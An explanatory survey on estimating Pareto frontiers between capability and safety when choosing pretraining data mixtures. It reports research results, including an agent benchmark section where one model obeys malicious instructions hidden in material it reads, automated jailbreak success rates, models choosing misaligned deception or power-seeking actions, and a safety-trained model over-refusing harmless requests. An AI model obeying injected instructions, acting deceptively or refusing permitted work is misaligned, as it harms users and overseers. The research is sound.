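# Estimating Pareto frontiers over training data mixtures

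## Data mixtures, objectives and the Pareto frontier

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Developers usually sort this text into domains, which are groups of documents with a common source or topic, and decide what share of the training tokens comes from each domain. These shares are called mixture weights, and together they make up the data mixture. A model learns different things from different text, so the mixture affects several properties of the finished model, and a mixture that improves one property may worsen another. The Pareto frontier describes the best available trade-offs among these properties.

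A training corpus can combine general web text, mathematics and safety-related text. Developers mostly have to create the safety-related text themselves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes two such datasets, both derived from harmful web content: RefuseWeb, in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and Moral Education, which turns the same material into ethics lessons. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used language models to write millions of articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mix of filtered web pages, mathematics and rewritten safety text, along with some programming and synthetic text. They scored safety and capability separately.

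Domain boundaries are partly a matter of taste. In *Olmix*, a study that grew out of building the open Olmo 3 models, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) count anything from a whole source to a single topic within a source as a domain, and split one web corpus into 24 topics.

No share can be negative, and the shares must sum to one. The set of all such mixtures is the simplex. For three domains it is a filled triangle. Each corner is a corpus made of one domain only, each edge leaves one domain out, and the inside contains every mixture of all three. With K domains the simplex has K − 1 dimensions, because any K − 1 shares determine the remaining one. If a run uses R tokens and domain i has share wᵢ, that domain supplies wᵢ × R tokens.

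### Fixed budget or added data

Suppose a run has a budget of 100 billion tokens, split 80% web, 15% mathematics and 5% safety text, and someone wants to double the safety share to 10%. The extra 5 billion tokens could replace only web text (75/15/10), only mathematics (80/10/10), or both in proportion (about 75.8/14.2/10). These are different experiments. If the model gets worse at mathematics with the 80/10/10 split, the loss of mathematics text may be the whole cause. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long dealt with this problem in product recipes, where the taste of a food depends on the proportions of its ingredients and the effect of adding one ingredient can't be separated from the effect of removing whatever it replaces.

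Some mixtures in the triangle may also be infeasible. If only 2 billion distinct tokens of safety text exist, a 10% share of that run requires training on all of it five times. *LinMix* (2026) notes that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes, and that some groups therefore cap the number of passes, which excludes parts of the simplex. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no harm from up to four passes. A cap of four would limit the safety share here to 8%.

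The other way to get more safety text into a model is to add it without removing other data. Safety text rises from 5 billion tokens to 10 billion, web text and mathematics stay at 95 billion combined, and the training run grows by 5%, to 105 billion. The shares of web text and mathematics fall slightly, to 76.2% and 14.3%, but the model trains on exactly as many tokens of each as before.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both designs to study the effect of computer code. In the fixed-budget series, every model read 132 billion tokens, so a model on 90% code saw only 13.2 billion tokens of ordinary language. In the added-data series, every model read 132 billion tokens of language, and the total grew as 132/(1 − m), where m is the share of code, up to 264 billion tokens at m = 0.5. Code helped with multi-digit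 arithmetic in both series. Accuracy peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall under the fixed budget, while it kept rising modestly in the added-data series. This contrast is limited because the added-data series stops at 50% code, and its accuracy might also have fallen beyond that point. Some tests of linguistic and factual knowledge got worse with more code under both designs. Displacement of language text can't fully explain that decline, because the added-data models lost none.

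Adding data to a fixed base suits questions about the effect of a single ingredient. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic text affects a model in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and raised the proportion of text from the forum 4chan from 0% to 25%, so that a bad result could not be attributed to a loss of clean text. However, the models with the most 4chan text also trained on more text overall, 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

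A fixed budget is usually better for choosing a mixture, because compute is limited and so each token of safety text takes the place of a token of something else. Petty and colleagues give the case for adding data instead, arguing that a developer who wants a model to be better at code will often just add code, and that more data is better than less in absolute terms. That is reasonable when data is scarce and compute is not. Results from the two designs shouldn't be placed on the same frontier unless the comparison accounts for the extra training. Petty and colleagues accounted for it by also training language-only models on the same enlarged totals.

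### Objectives and dominance

An objective is a measured outcome that the developer wants to optimize, defined here so that lower is better. This section uses two objectives as examples: capability error (the share of benchmark questions a model gets wrong) and harmful-response rate (the share of test prompts to which it gives a harmful answer).

The number of objectives need not match the number of domains. They match in Phan's *Revisiting Data Mixing Through the Lens of Multi-Objective Optimization*, which treats the model's loss (its average prediction error) on each training domain as a separate objective. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict every kind of text well, but less suitable for safety, since a model can predict safety-related text very well and still behave badly.

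One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives cover everything that matters, nobody has a reason to prefer a dominated result, whatever their priorities. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. A result on the frontier can be improved on one objective only by making it worse on another.

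Tice and colleagues trained a baseline model on ordinary web text and a second model on the same text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. Both then went through identical post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios and the second model in 9%. But the second model averaged 0.45 on seven capability benchmarks, against 0.49 for the baseline, so neither model dominates the other on these measures.

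A mixture is a point in the simplex, chosen by the developer, while the frontier lies in a space whose axes are the objectives. The phrase "Pareto-optimal mixtures" can blur this distinction. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) calls the best choices the Pareto-optimal set and their outcomes the Pareto front. Only training connects mixtures to outcomes, and it need not preserve distances. Two quite different mixtures may produce the same outcome, and a mixture halfway between two good ones may produce an outcome far from halfway between theirs.

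### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Five training runs, each on a different mixture under the same token budget, give these results:

| Run | Capability error | Harmful-response rate | Hypervolume lost without this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.014 |

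B dominates D, with a capability error of 0.36 against 0.55 and a harmful-response rate of 0.40 against 0.45. C also dominates D. No run dominates any of the other four. Among these, the harmful-response rate falls as capability error rises from A to B to C to E, so a run that does better than another on one objective does worse on the other.

The last column needs explaining. It is often useful to compare whole sets of results, say the sets that two search methods produced, and for that one wants a single number per set. The usual number is the hypervolume. It requires a reference point, the worst outcome still worth counting, which is (0.70, 0.70) here. Each run dominates a rectangle that stretches from its own position to the reference point. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once. (With three objectives it is a volume, hence the name.)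 Cutting the area into strips along the capability axis makes the sum easy:

- from 0.30 to 0.36, only A reaches: 0.06 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.006
- from 0.36 to 0.50, B reaches lowest: 0.14 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.042
- from 0.50 to 0.60, C reaches lowest: 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.34) = 0.036
- from 0.60 to 0.70, E reaches lowest: 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.050

The total is 0.134. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. Without C, B's strip would extend to 0.60 and cover 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072, and the total would fall to 0.128. C therefore adds only 0.006, far less than the 0.036 in its strip, because B's rectangle already covers most of that strip.

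Hypervolume is popular because it respects dominance. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that a set of results that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. One weakness is that hypervolume depends on a reference point, which *Efficient Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement Using Box Decomposition Algorithms* (2019) leaves the user to supply. The choice matters most at the ends of the frontier. Moving the point to (0.80, 0.80) doubles the contributions of A and E, to 0.012 and 0.028, but leaves those of B and C unchanged. A reference point far from the frontier therefore rewards a search for finding extreme models, including ones that no developer would release.

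The hypervolume doesn't determine which of A, B, C and E is best. A developer could decide by choosing weights for the two objectives and comparing the weighted sums. A hard limit might also settle the choice. For example, if the developer will accept a harmful-response rate of at most 25%, only E qualifies.

### Why the frontier is an estimate

Five runs sample only some of the mixtures in the triangle, but the true frontier depends on all of them, and evaluating each one takes a training run. Tice and colleagues report that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so five runs at that size would take about 100,000 hours. Smaller models take far less time. Li and colleagues trained each of their one-billion-parameter models in under 200 H100 hours, and this saving is why researchers use proxy runs, which are small runs that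 stand in for large ones.

The scores are also noisy. Two models trained on the same mixture will score differently if they use different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the documents. Scores also fluctuate within a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model. They also found that, across benchmarks, this fluctuation late in training correlates strongly with the variation between seeds, so developers can roughly estimate the noise without repeating runs.

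How much the noise matters depends on the size of the gap being measured. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a 72-run grid of seeds in which scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49 points, while adding synthetic text raised them by about 5, too much to be luck. Neighbours on a frontier can be much closer together. If each harmful-response rate in the invented example came from 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between B and C would be about 0.03, half the gap between them, even without variation between seeds. With moderately bad luck, C would look worse than B on both objectives and drop off the frontier. The real pair from Tice and colleagues has a similar uncertainty in capability, because their budget did not allow repeat seeds. Judging by the 72-run grid, their four-point loss is probably too large to be noise, though the models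 and tests there were different. If the true loss were zero, the model with the synthetic documents would dominate the baseline, and there would be no trade-off.

The simplex also gains a dimension with every added domain. If shares can vary only in steps of 10%, three domains give 66 possible mixtures, seven give 8,008, and seventeen, the number in the corpus that Mao and Du analysed, give more than 5 million. Nobody searches such a large space by brute force. Chen and colleagues found that the number of small runs needed to learn a good mixture grows only in proportion to the number of domains, but this relies on outcomes changing smoothly enough with the shares for a fitted function to predict the results of untested mixtures.

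The work therefore goes in roughly this order. The developer first chooses the measurements, because any faults in them affect every later step. The next decision is whether to combine the objectives into one score or keep them separate, which determines which mixtures are worth trying. After the proxy runs, the developer either fits a function that predicts outcomes from the shares or uses a search that proposes new mixtures based on the results so far. A search alternates with further proxy runs. The developer then confirms the promising mixtures in fresh and preferably larger runs, because lucky runs are the most likely to have looked undominated. The last step is to choose one mixture. In the example, going from B to E cuts harmful responses by 20 percentage points but raises capability error by 24, and the developer has to decide whether that is worth it.

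## Choosing the stage of training at which safety is measured

A model's harmful-response rate depends on when it is measured. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Many developers then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Some also steer the finished model while it runs, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again. A developer could measure safety after any of these steps. The choice matters because each step can change the scores of some mixtures more than others, so a mixture that looks dominated at one stage can be on the frontier at the next.

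### Toxic text before and after steering

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of their training data, but Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that this makes models worse both at identifying toxic text and at most kinds of question answering. Developers of base models therefore have to trade lower toxicity against capability. Li and colleagues pointed out that fewer and fewer people use base models without post-training. They also knew of evidence that DPO only bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it might work better on a model that has learned the subject well.

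In their added-data series, Li and colleagues raised the proportion of 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, up to 25%. At each step, they trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, with different seeds. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign statements and toxic ones targeting 13 demographic groups. It also continued 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic completions. Perspective API, an automated rater, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. To measure any decline in capability, they used the model's cross-entropy loss on a sample of ordinary web text.

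The main treatment was a form of steering, inference-time intervention. It relies on probes, simple linear classifiers that try to tell toxic text from harmless text by looking at the activity of a single attention head (one of the units that carry information between tokens). Li and colleagues picked 30 of the model's 384 heads and, as the model wrote, shifted their activity away from toxicity. A bigger shift removes more toxicity but also raises the loss. They tried three strengths and, as a simpler alternative, a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. Lower is better in every numerical column here:

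| Pretraining data | Treatment | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Undominated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 2.60 | 41.40 | 31.15 | Both |
| Clean | Prompt | 2.62 | 32.12 | 31.00 | Neither |
| Clean | Weak steering | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 | RealToxicityPrompts |
| Clean | Medium steering | 2.72 | 28.31 | 20.41 | Neither |
| Clean | Strong steering | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 | RealToxicityPrompts |
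| 10% 4chan | None | 2.62 | 49.50 | 46.08 | Neither |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | Both |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 | Both |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 | Both |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 3.23 | 2.63 | 7.11 | Both |

Without treatment, the clean model dominates the 4chan model on both tests, so a developer who scored only base models would discard the 4chan mixture. Weak steering raises the loss of each model by 0.03, but it lowers ToxiGen toxicity by 5 points in the clean model and by 33 points in the 4chan model. The 4chan model with weak steering dominates the clean model with strong steering, with lower loss (2.65 vs. 2.88) and lower ToxiGen toxicity (16.25 vs. 19.82). The untreated clean model is the only clean-data entry left on the ToxiGen frontier, because it has the lowest loss of all the models.

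The results on RealToxicityPrompts are more mixed. The clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88, toxicity 13.33) stays on the frontier, because the 4chan model only gets toxicity down to 14.28 with medium steering, and its loss rises to 3.23 when it goes lower. The clean model with weak steering also stays on the frontier, but only by a hundredth of a point of toxicity, which is surely noise. Li and colleagues trained the probes in their analysis on labelled ToxiGen text. If the steering used the same probes, that would help explain why it works so much better on ToxiGen.

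A base model contributes a single point to the frontier, but an adjustable treatment such as steering lets the same training run contribute a curve, with one point for each strength. Strong steering raises the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan model's by 0.61, so comparing two mixtures at equal strength can mislead, and it is more useful to compare their whole curves.

Steering is less common than fine-tuning, so the results with standard post-training matter more for most developers. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was small. Going from 0% to 10% 4chan lowered toxicity from 39.27 to 37.62 on ToxiGen and from 28.00 to 25.78 on RealToxicityPrompts, but raised the loss from 2.68 to 2.71, so neither mixture dominates. The benefit was much larger with DPO, where the same change in data lowered toxicity from 38.86 to 27.45 on ToxiGen and from 29.67 to 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts,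 and raised the loss by 0.02. After DPO, the model with 5% 4chan was better than the clean model on all three measures, though its loss was only 0.01 lower. The 10% model after DPO, with a loss of 2.73 and a RealToxicityPrompts toxicity of 13.02, also dominates the clean model with strong steering on those two measures, so the steered model stays on the frontier only if DPO is not an option.

### Why toxic text might help

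Li and colleagues explain the reversal by what they call entanglement. A language model represents many more features than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

At a value near 0, steering along vᵢ barely changes the other features, while near 1 it also changes at least one other feature. When a corpus contains very little toxic text, toxicity may share a direction with unrelated, more common concepts, and steering against that direction damages those concepts too.

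The first test of this idea used tiny transformers that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Four of the features came from a source that supplied less training data than the others. When that source supplied more data, the entanglement of its features fell sharply, towards the average for the rest. In the one-billion-parameter models, probes for toxicity were on average only about one percentage point more accurate after training on 25% 4chan than on clean text. But the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and a few such heads are enough for steering.

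The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Li and colleagues did not show that lower entanglement caused the better steering in the larger models. The explanation also doesn't account for why the benefit peaked. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below the clean model's level.

Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because its steered toxicity on ToxiGen was the lowest, so its ToxiGen figures slightly overstate its advantage. But picking the best of six proportions is unlikely to create a 20-point gap, and the results on RealToxicityPrompts and with DPO also favor the 10% model. The evidence from deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, which succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model.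 Under strong steering the rates were 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 requests, a gap of 7.5 points is only about one and a half standard errors.

The larger limitation is that the 4chan text was added to the clean text, whereas under a fixed budget it would have displaced some of it. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing saved copies of the models that had trained on equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.1% with 10% 4chan text. Guessing would give 25%, so models this small have little room to differ. The steered toxicity scores, and therefore the reversal, still come from the added-data runs. The reversal was also shown for only one kind of harm, one source of toxic text and models far smaller than those people use.

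### Does the reversal hold elsewhere?

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest parallel is a side result from Tice and colleagues, whose models differed in what they read about AI systems. Besides the baseline and the model with documents about well-behaved AI, they trained one model on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI, and another with about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave. They tested all four before and after identical post-training, using questions that offer one aligned and one misaligned action. For the post-trained models, the table gives results under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

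| Pretraining data | Misaligned answers, base model | Misaligned answers, post-trained | Capability average, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% | 0.49 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% | 0.48 |
| About 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 21% | 0.46 |
| About 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% | 0.45 |

Training on documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave worse before post-training but better after it. If the capability averages also roughly describe the base models, then before post-training the baseline dominates the model trained on these documents. After post-training, none of the four models dominates another. Tice and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the one Li and colleagues proposed, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to target in post-training.

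This result warrants caution. When Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42–43% of the time, more often than the baseline. The model trained on such documents throughout also began to choose misaligned actions less often during the last part of pretraining, before any post-training and while the documents were still in its training data. Tice and colleagues could not explain this decline. Their error bars cover variation between prompts but not between seeds.

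The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best both before and after post-training. In the base models, these documents also reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 6% on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents. But the model's lead over the baseline on the original questions shrank from 36 percentage points to 24 after post-training. Without a system prompt, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 9% to 13% during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in subject matter, because their documents and test questions concern deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern misuse, such as requests for toxic content. Scoring only the base models would have identified the best model here but exaggerated its advantage.

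Harmful text doesn't always help, and whether it does may depend on what it teaches. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that exposure helps with propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They expect filtering to work for specialised facts that appear in only a small part of a corpus, since a model can't easily reconstruct those from other text. They proposed this hypothesis to reconcile their own success at filtering with the results on toxicity, and neither set of experiments tested it directly.

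The way a developer filters training data can also affect later refusal training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares two filters that target the same subject, one removing individual tokens and the other removing whole documents. It then reports an attempt to teach the filtered models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. Compared with the unfiltered model, refusal training worked better after token-level filtering and worse after document-level filtering, when the models also tended to refuse ordinary requests. A score taken before refusal training could not show this difference.

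### When post-training makes every mixture look safe

Post-training can also hide differences between mixtures. *Safety Pretraining* reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, for 1.7-billion-parameter models at three stages. Base models don't hold conversations, so the researchers rewrote the requests as passages to complete. The standard base model complied 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model pretrained with the full set of safety measures. Instruction tuning with roughly 10% refusal examples then brought both rates close to zero. If the frontier were estimated at that stage, the mixtures would barely differ in measured safety, and the developer would choose the most capable model.

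The third stage was a round of benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This small amount of training brought the standard model's attack success rate back up to 38.8%, undoing much of what safety tuning had appeared to achieve. The safety-pretrained model's rate rose only slightly.

At this last stage, *Safety Pretraining* also compares several data recipes. Keeping only text that a safety classifier rated entirely safe raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe text rewritten to explain its context and dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%. Refusal dialogues brought it to 25.1%, and ethics lessons to 20.0%. Average scores on capability benchmarks hardly changed, at 42.8% for raw text, 42.7% for safe text only, 43.5% with the rewritten text and 42.9% for the complete recipe.

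On these numbers, training on raw text dominates training on safe text only, and the recipe with rewritten text dominates both. The complete recipe scores 0.6 points lower on capability than the rewritten-text recipe but reduces harmful compliance by a further 13.6 points, so both are on the frontier. The capability difference is small enough that it could be noise.

The comparison in *Safety Pretraining* covers only the stage after benign fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the safe-only model was worse from the start or was better before fine-tuning. The failure of the safe-only recipe therefore may not be another case of the reversal that Li and colleagues found, although *Safety Pretraining* offers a similar explanation, that a model with no experience of unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The results do show that less harmful text in pretraining doesn't necessarily lead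 to less harmful behaviour in the model that people eventually use.

### Differences that appear only with further training

Two models that score alike after supervised fine-tuning can still diverge later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies of it on a further 500 million tokens each. Each copy used a different source: general web text, filtered web text, discussion of norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO, which rewarded general helpfulness. The main comparison used three seeds.

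After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy, to roughly 57%, and by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy, to roughly 64%. The safety-text copy was 0.9 points worse on average across four capability tests, a gap that was already present before DPO. A developer who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would therefore see the web-text copy slightly ahead on both objectives and treat the safety-text copy as dominated. After DPO, neither copy dominates, because the safety-text copy refuses more harmful requests and the web-text copy scores higher on the capability tests.

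The effect also appeared outside DPO, when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and only 6.1 in the safety-text copy. Refusal also fell less with safety text in a similar experiment on Pythia, a model from another family, although the two copies started further apart there.

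The safety text protected refusal in general. The safety-text copy also refused harmless or borderline requests more often, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. The benefit of the safety text would therefore look large if the objective counted refusals, but small if it measured harmful output.

The protection also depended on the amount of safety text relative to prior training, as well as on the safety text coming last. When the 500 million tokens of safety text equaled about 1% of prior training, they prevented a loss of 9.1 points in the refusal rate (on the full set of test prompts, including some that overlapped with the training text). At 0.1%, the safety text prevented a loss of 3.0 points, but results varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. For a model that had already read 4 trillion tokens,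 it prevented a loss of about half a point. 500 million tokens therefore probably wouldn't give a large model protection similar to that seen at 1%. Whether safety text equal to 1% of a multi-trillion-token run would do so is an open question, and testing it would be expensive.

### Matching the stage to the release

It is sensible to score safety on the model in the form people will use. That means scoring it after every step the developer plans to apply and, if other people can change the model, after the changes they are likely to make.

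For a chat model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the model to measure is the fully post-trained one, with its usual system prompt and any steering switched on. The developer controls all of these, so a mixture that works well only with them is a legitimate choice. The 10% 4chan mixture could be one example, and a frontier estimated from base models would have excluded it for a fault that users would never encounter.

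If the developer publishes the weights, the right stage for measuring safety changes, because users can then undo some safety treatments. Steering is applied while the model runs, so anyone with a copy can leave it out. Without steering, the 4chan model's ToxiGen score is 49.50 instead of 16.25. DPO changes the weights, so its effects remain until someone trains the model further. Many users of open models do this, usually for harmless reasons, so the developer should score each candidate again after a short round of benign fine-tuning, as *Safety Pretraining* does. The same applies to a hosted model if customers can fine-tune it. Durability against deliberate tampering should be a separate objective. O'Brien and colleagues measured it by how well a model withstands fine-tuning intended to restore what its developer removed.

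A developer who releases a base model should score that model, using passages to complete or multiple-choice questions, because it won't reliably follow instructions. But most people will post-train the model before using it, and their recipes will vary, so it is also worth running at least one standard recipe on each candidate to see whether the ranking changes.

Capability should be measured at the same stage as safety. Li and colleagues would have missed the harm to capability from strong steering if they had not measured loss with the steering on. Each mixture should also go through the same post-training, preferably the recipe that the final model will receive. The 4chan mixture's advantage differed greatly between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so a substitute recipe could produce the wrong frontier.

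Supervised fine-tuning adds little compute to a large run. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for it, less than 1% of the 550 billion they used in pretraining. The same recipe would add 20% to a proxy run of 20 billion tokens, so a developer with many proxy runs may need a shorter version. The developer should then check on a few mixtures that the shorter version gives the same ranking as the full one.

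Some developers release a model in more than one form, for example by selling access to a chat model and publishing the base weights. Each form has its own safety score, and a mixture can do well on one and badly on the other. Averaging the scores would hide that conflict, so it is better to treat them as separate objectives.

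## Checking that a safety score can serve as an objective

A safety score can be faulty even when it is measured at the right stage of training. It may conflict with other safety scores, rise simply because a model is more capable, be high for a model that refuses everything, or vary more from noise than from the data mixture. Any of these faults can put the wrong mixtures on the frontier. Developers can check for most of them on existing models, using little compute, before they start many proxy runs.

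### Agreement between safety scores

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and had no post-training. Four of the models then went through three safety benchmarks: ToxiGen; Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline; and AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, with each model's rank in brackets:

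| Pretraining data | ToxiGen | Do-Not-Answer | AdvBench | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 8.07 (1) | 28.22 (4) | 86.92 (3) | 8 |
| Comma | 9.04 (2) | 24.71 (3) | 92.12 (4) | 9 |
| Common Corpus (English) | 12.77 (4) | 21.62 (2) | 70.58 (1) | 7 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 10.21 (3) | 20.98 (1) | 85.77 (2) | 6 |

A different dataset is safest on each safety benchmark, so the frontier depends on which benchmark is the objective. Of these four models, the Nemotron model has the highest average on ten capability benchmarks, followed by the MixtureVitae model. With Do-Not-Answer as the safety objective, the Nemotron model dominates the other three, so the frontier is a single point. With ToxiGen, the frontier contains the Nemotron and MixtureVitae models. With AdvBench, it contains the Nemotron and Common Corpus models.

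Nemotron's 0.6-point lead over Common Corpus on Do-Not-Answer could easily be noise, especially since the comparison has only one model per dataset. But Common Corpus goes from last place on ToxiGen to first on AdvBench, where it leads by 15 points. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from the automated raters, because Nguyen and colleagues used one classifier for ToxiGen and another for the other two benchmarks.

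Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Add up each model's ranks, as in the last column, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The totals average 7.5, so S = 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5 and W = 60/540, or about 0.11. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three benchmarks. With only four models, though, a W this low can easily arise by chance.

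*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools, and finds similar disagreement. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach a target. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and among the safest on AgentHarm, but it obeyed the hidden instructions in AgentDojo almost every time.

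The figure of 0.10 needs a small correction. One model had no AgentHarm score, and ten of the remaining eleven scored zero on InjecAgent, so InjecAgent barely ranks them. Without it, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below the average of 0.33 for three random rankings.

Disagreement doesn't make a benchmark invalid, since benchmarks aimed at different behaviours needn't agree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) note this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, but they object to using one benchmark as a substitute for another. A better check is whether scores that are supposed to measure the same thing agree. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Both scores measure compliance with harmful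 requests, so this is reassuring, although the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

Even similar benchmarks can conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, though both benchmarks consist of harmful requests and the same classifier judged the replies. When two scores for the same harm conflict, the developer should read some of the replies to find out why before using either score. Scores for different harms can become separate objectives.

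### Capability and incoherence

A safety score may mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this in *Safetywashing* that is still useful. They collected dozens of models' results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models varied most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with higher safety scores meaning safer models. This correlation is +1 when two scores rank the models in the same order, −1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

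The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two safety benchmarks were at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark. Resistance to jailbreaks had weak negative correlations with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43.

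A safety score that rises with capability shrinks the frontier towards a single point. Suppose the developer in the invented example replaced the harmful-response rate with the error rate on a moral-knowledge test, and this rose and fell exactly with capability error. Run A, which has the lowest capability error, would then dominate B, C, D and E. The developer would conclude that there was no trade-off and choose A, which gives harmful answers to 60% of the test prompts.

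A strong negative correlation between safety and capability tends to put more runs on the frontier. If a safety score always falls as capability rises, no run dominates any other, so every run is on the frontier, including one that learned almost nothing, and the frontier doesn't narrow the choice of mixture. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons, and Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe. They found a correlation of −0.88 between capability and safety on its biology questions. This may be a real trade-off if the developer is worried about hazardous knowledge.

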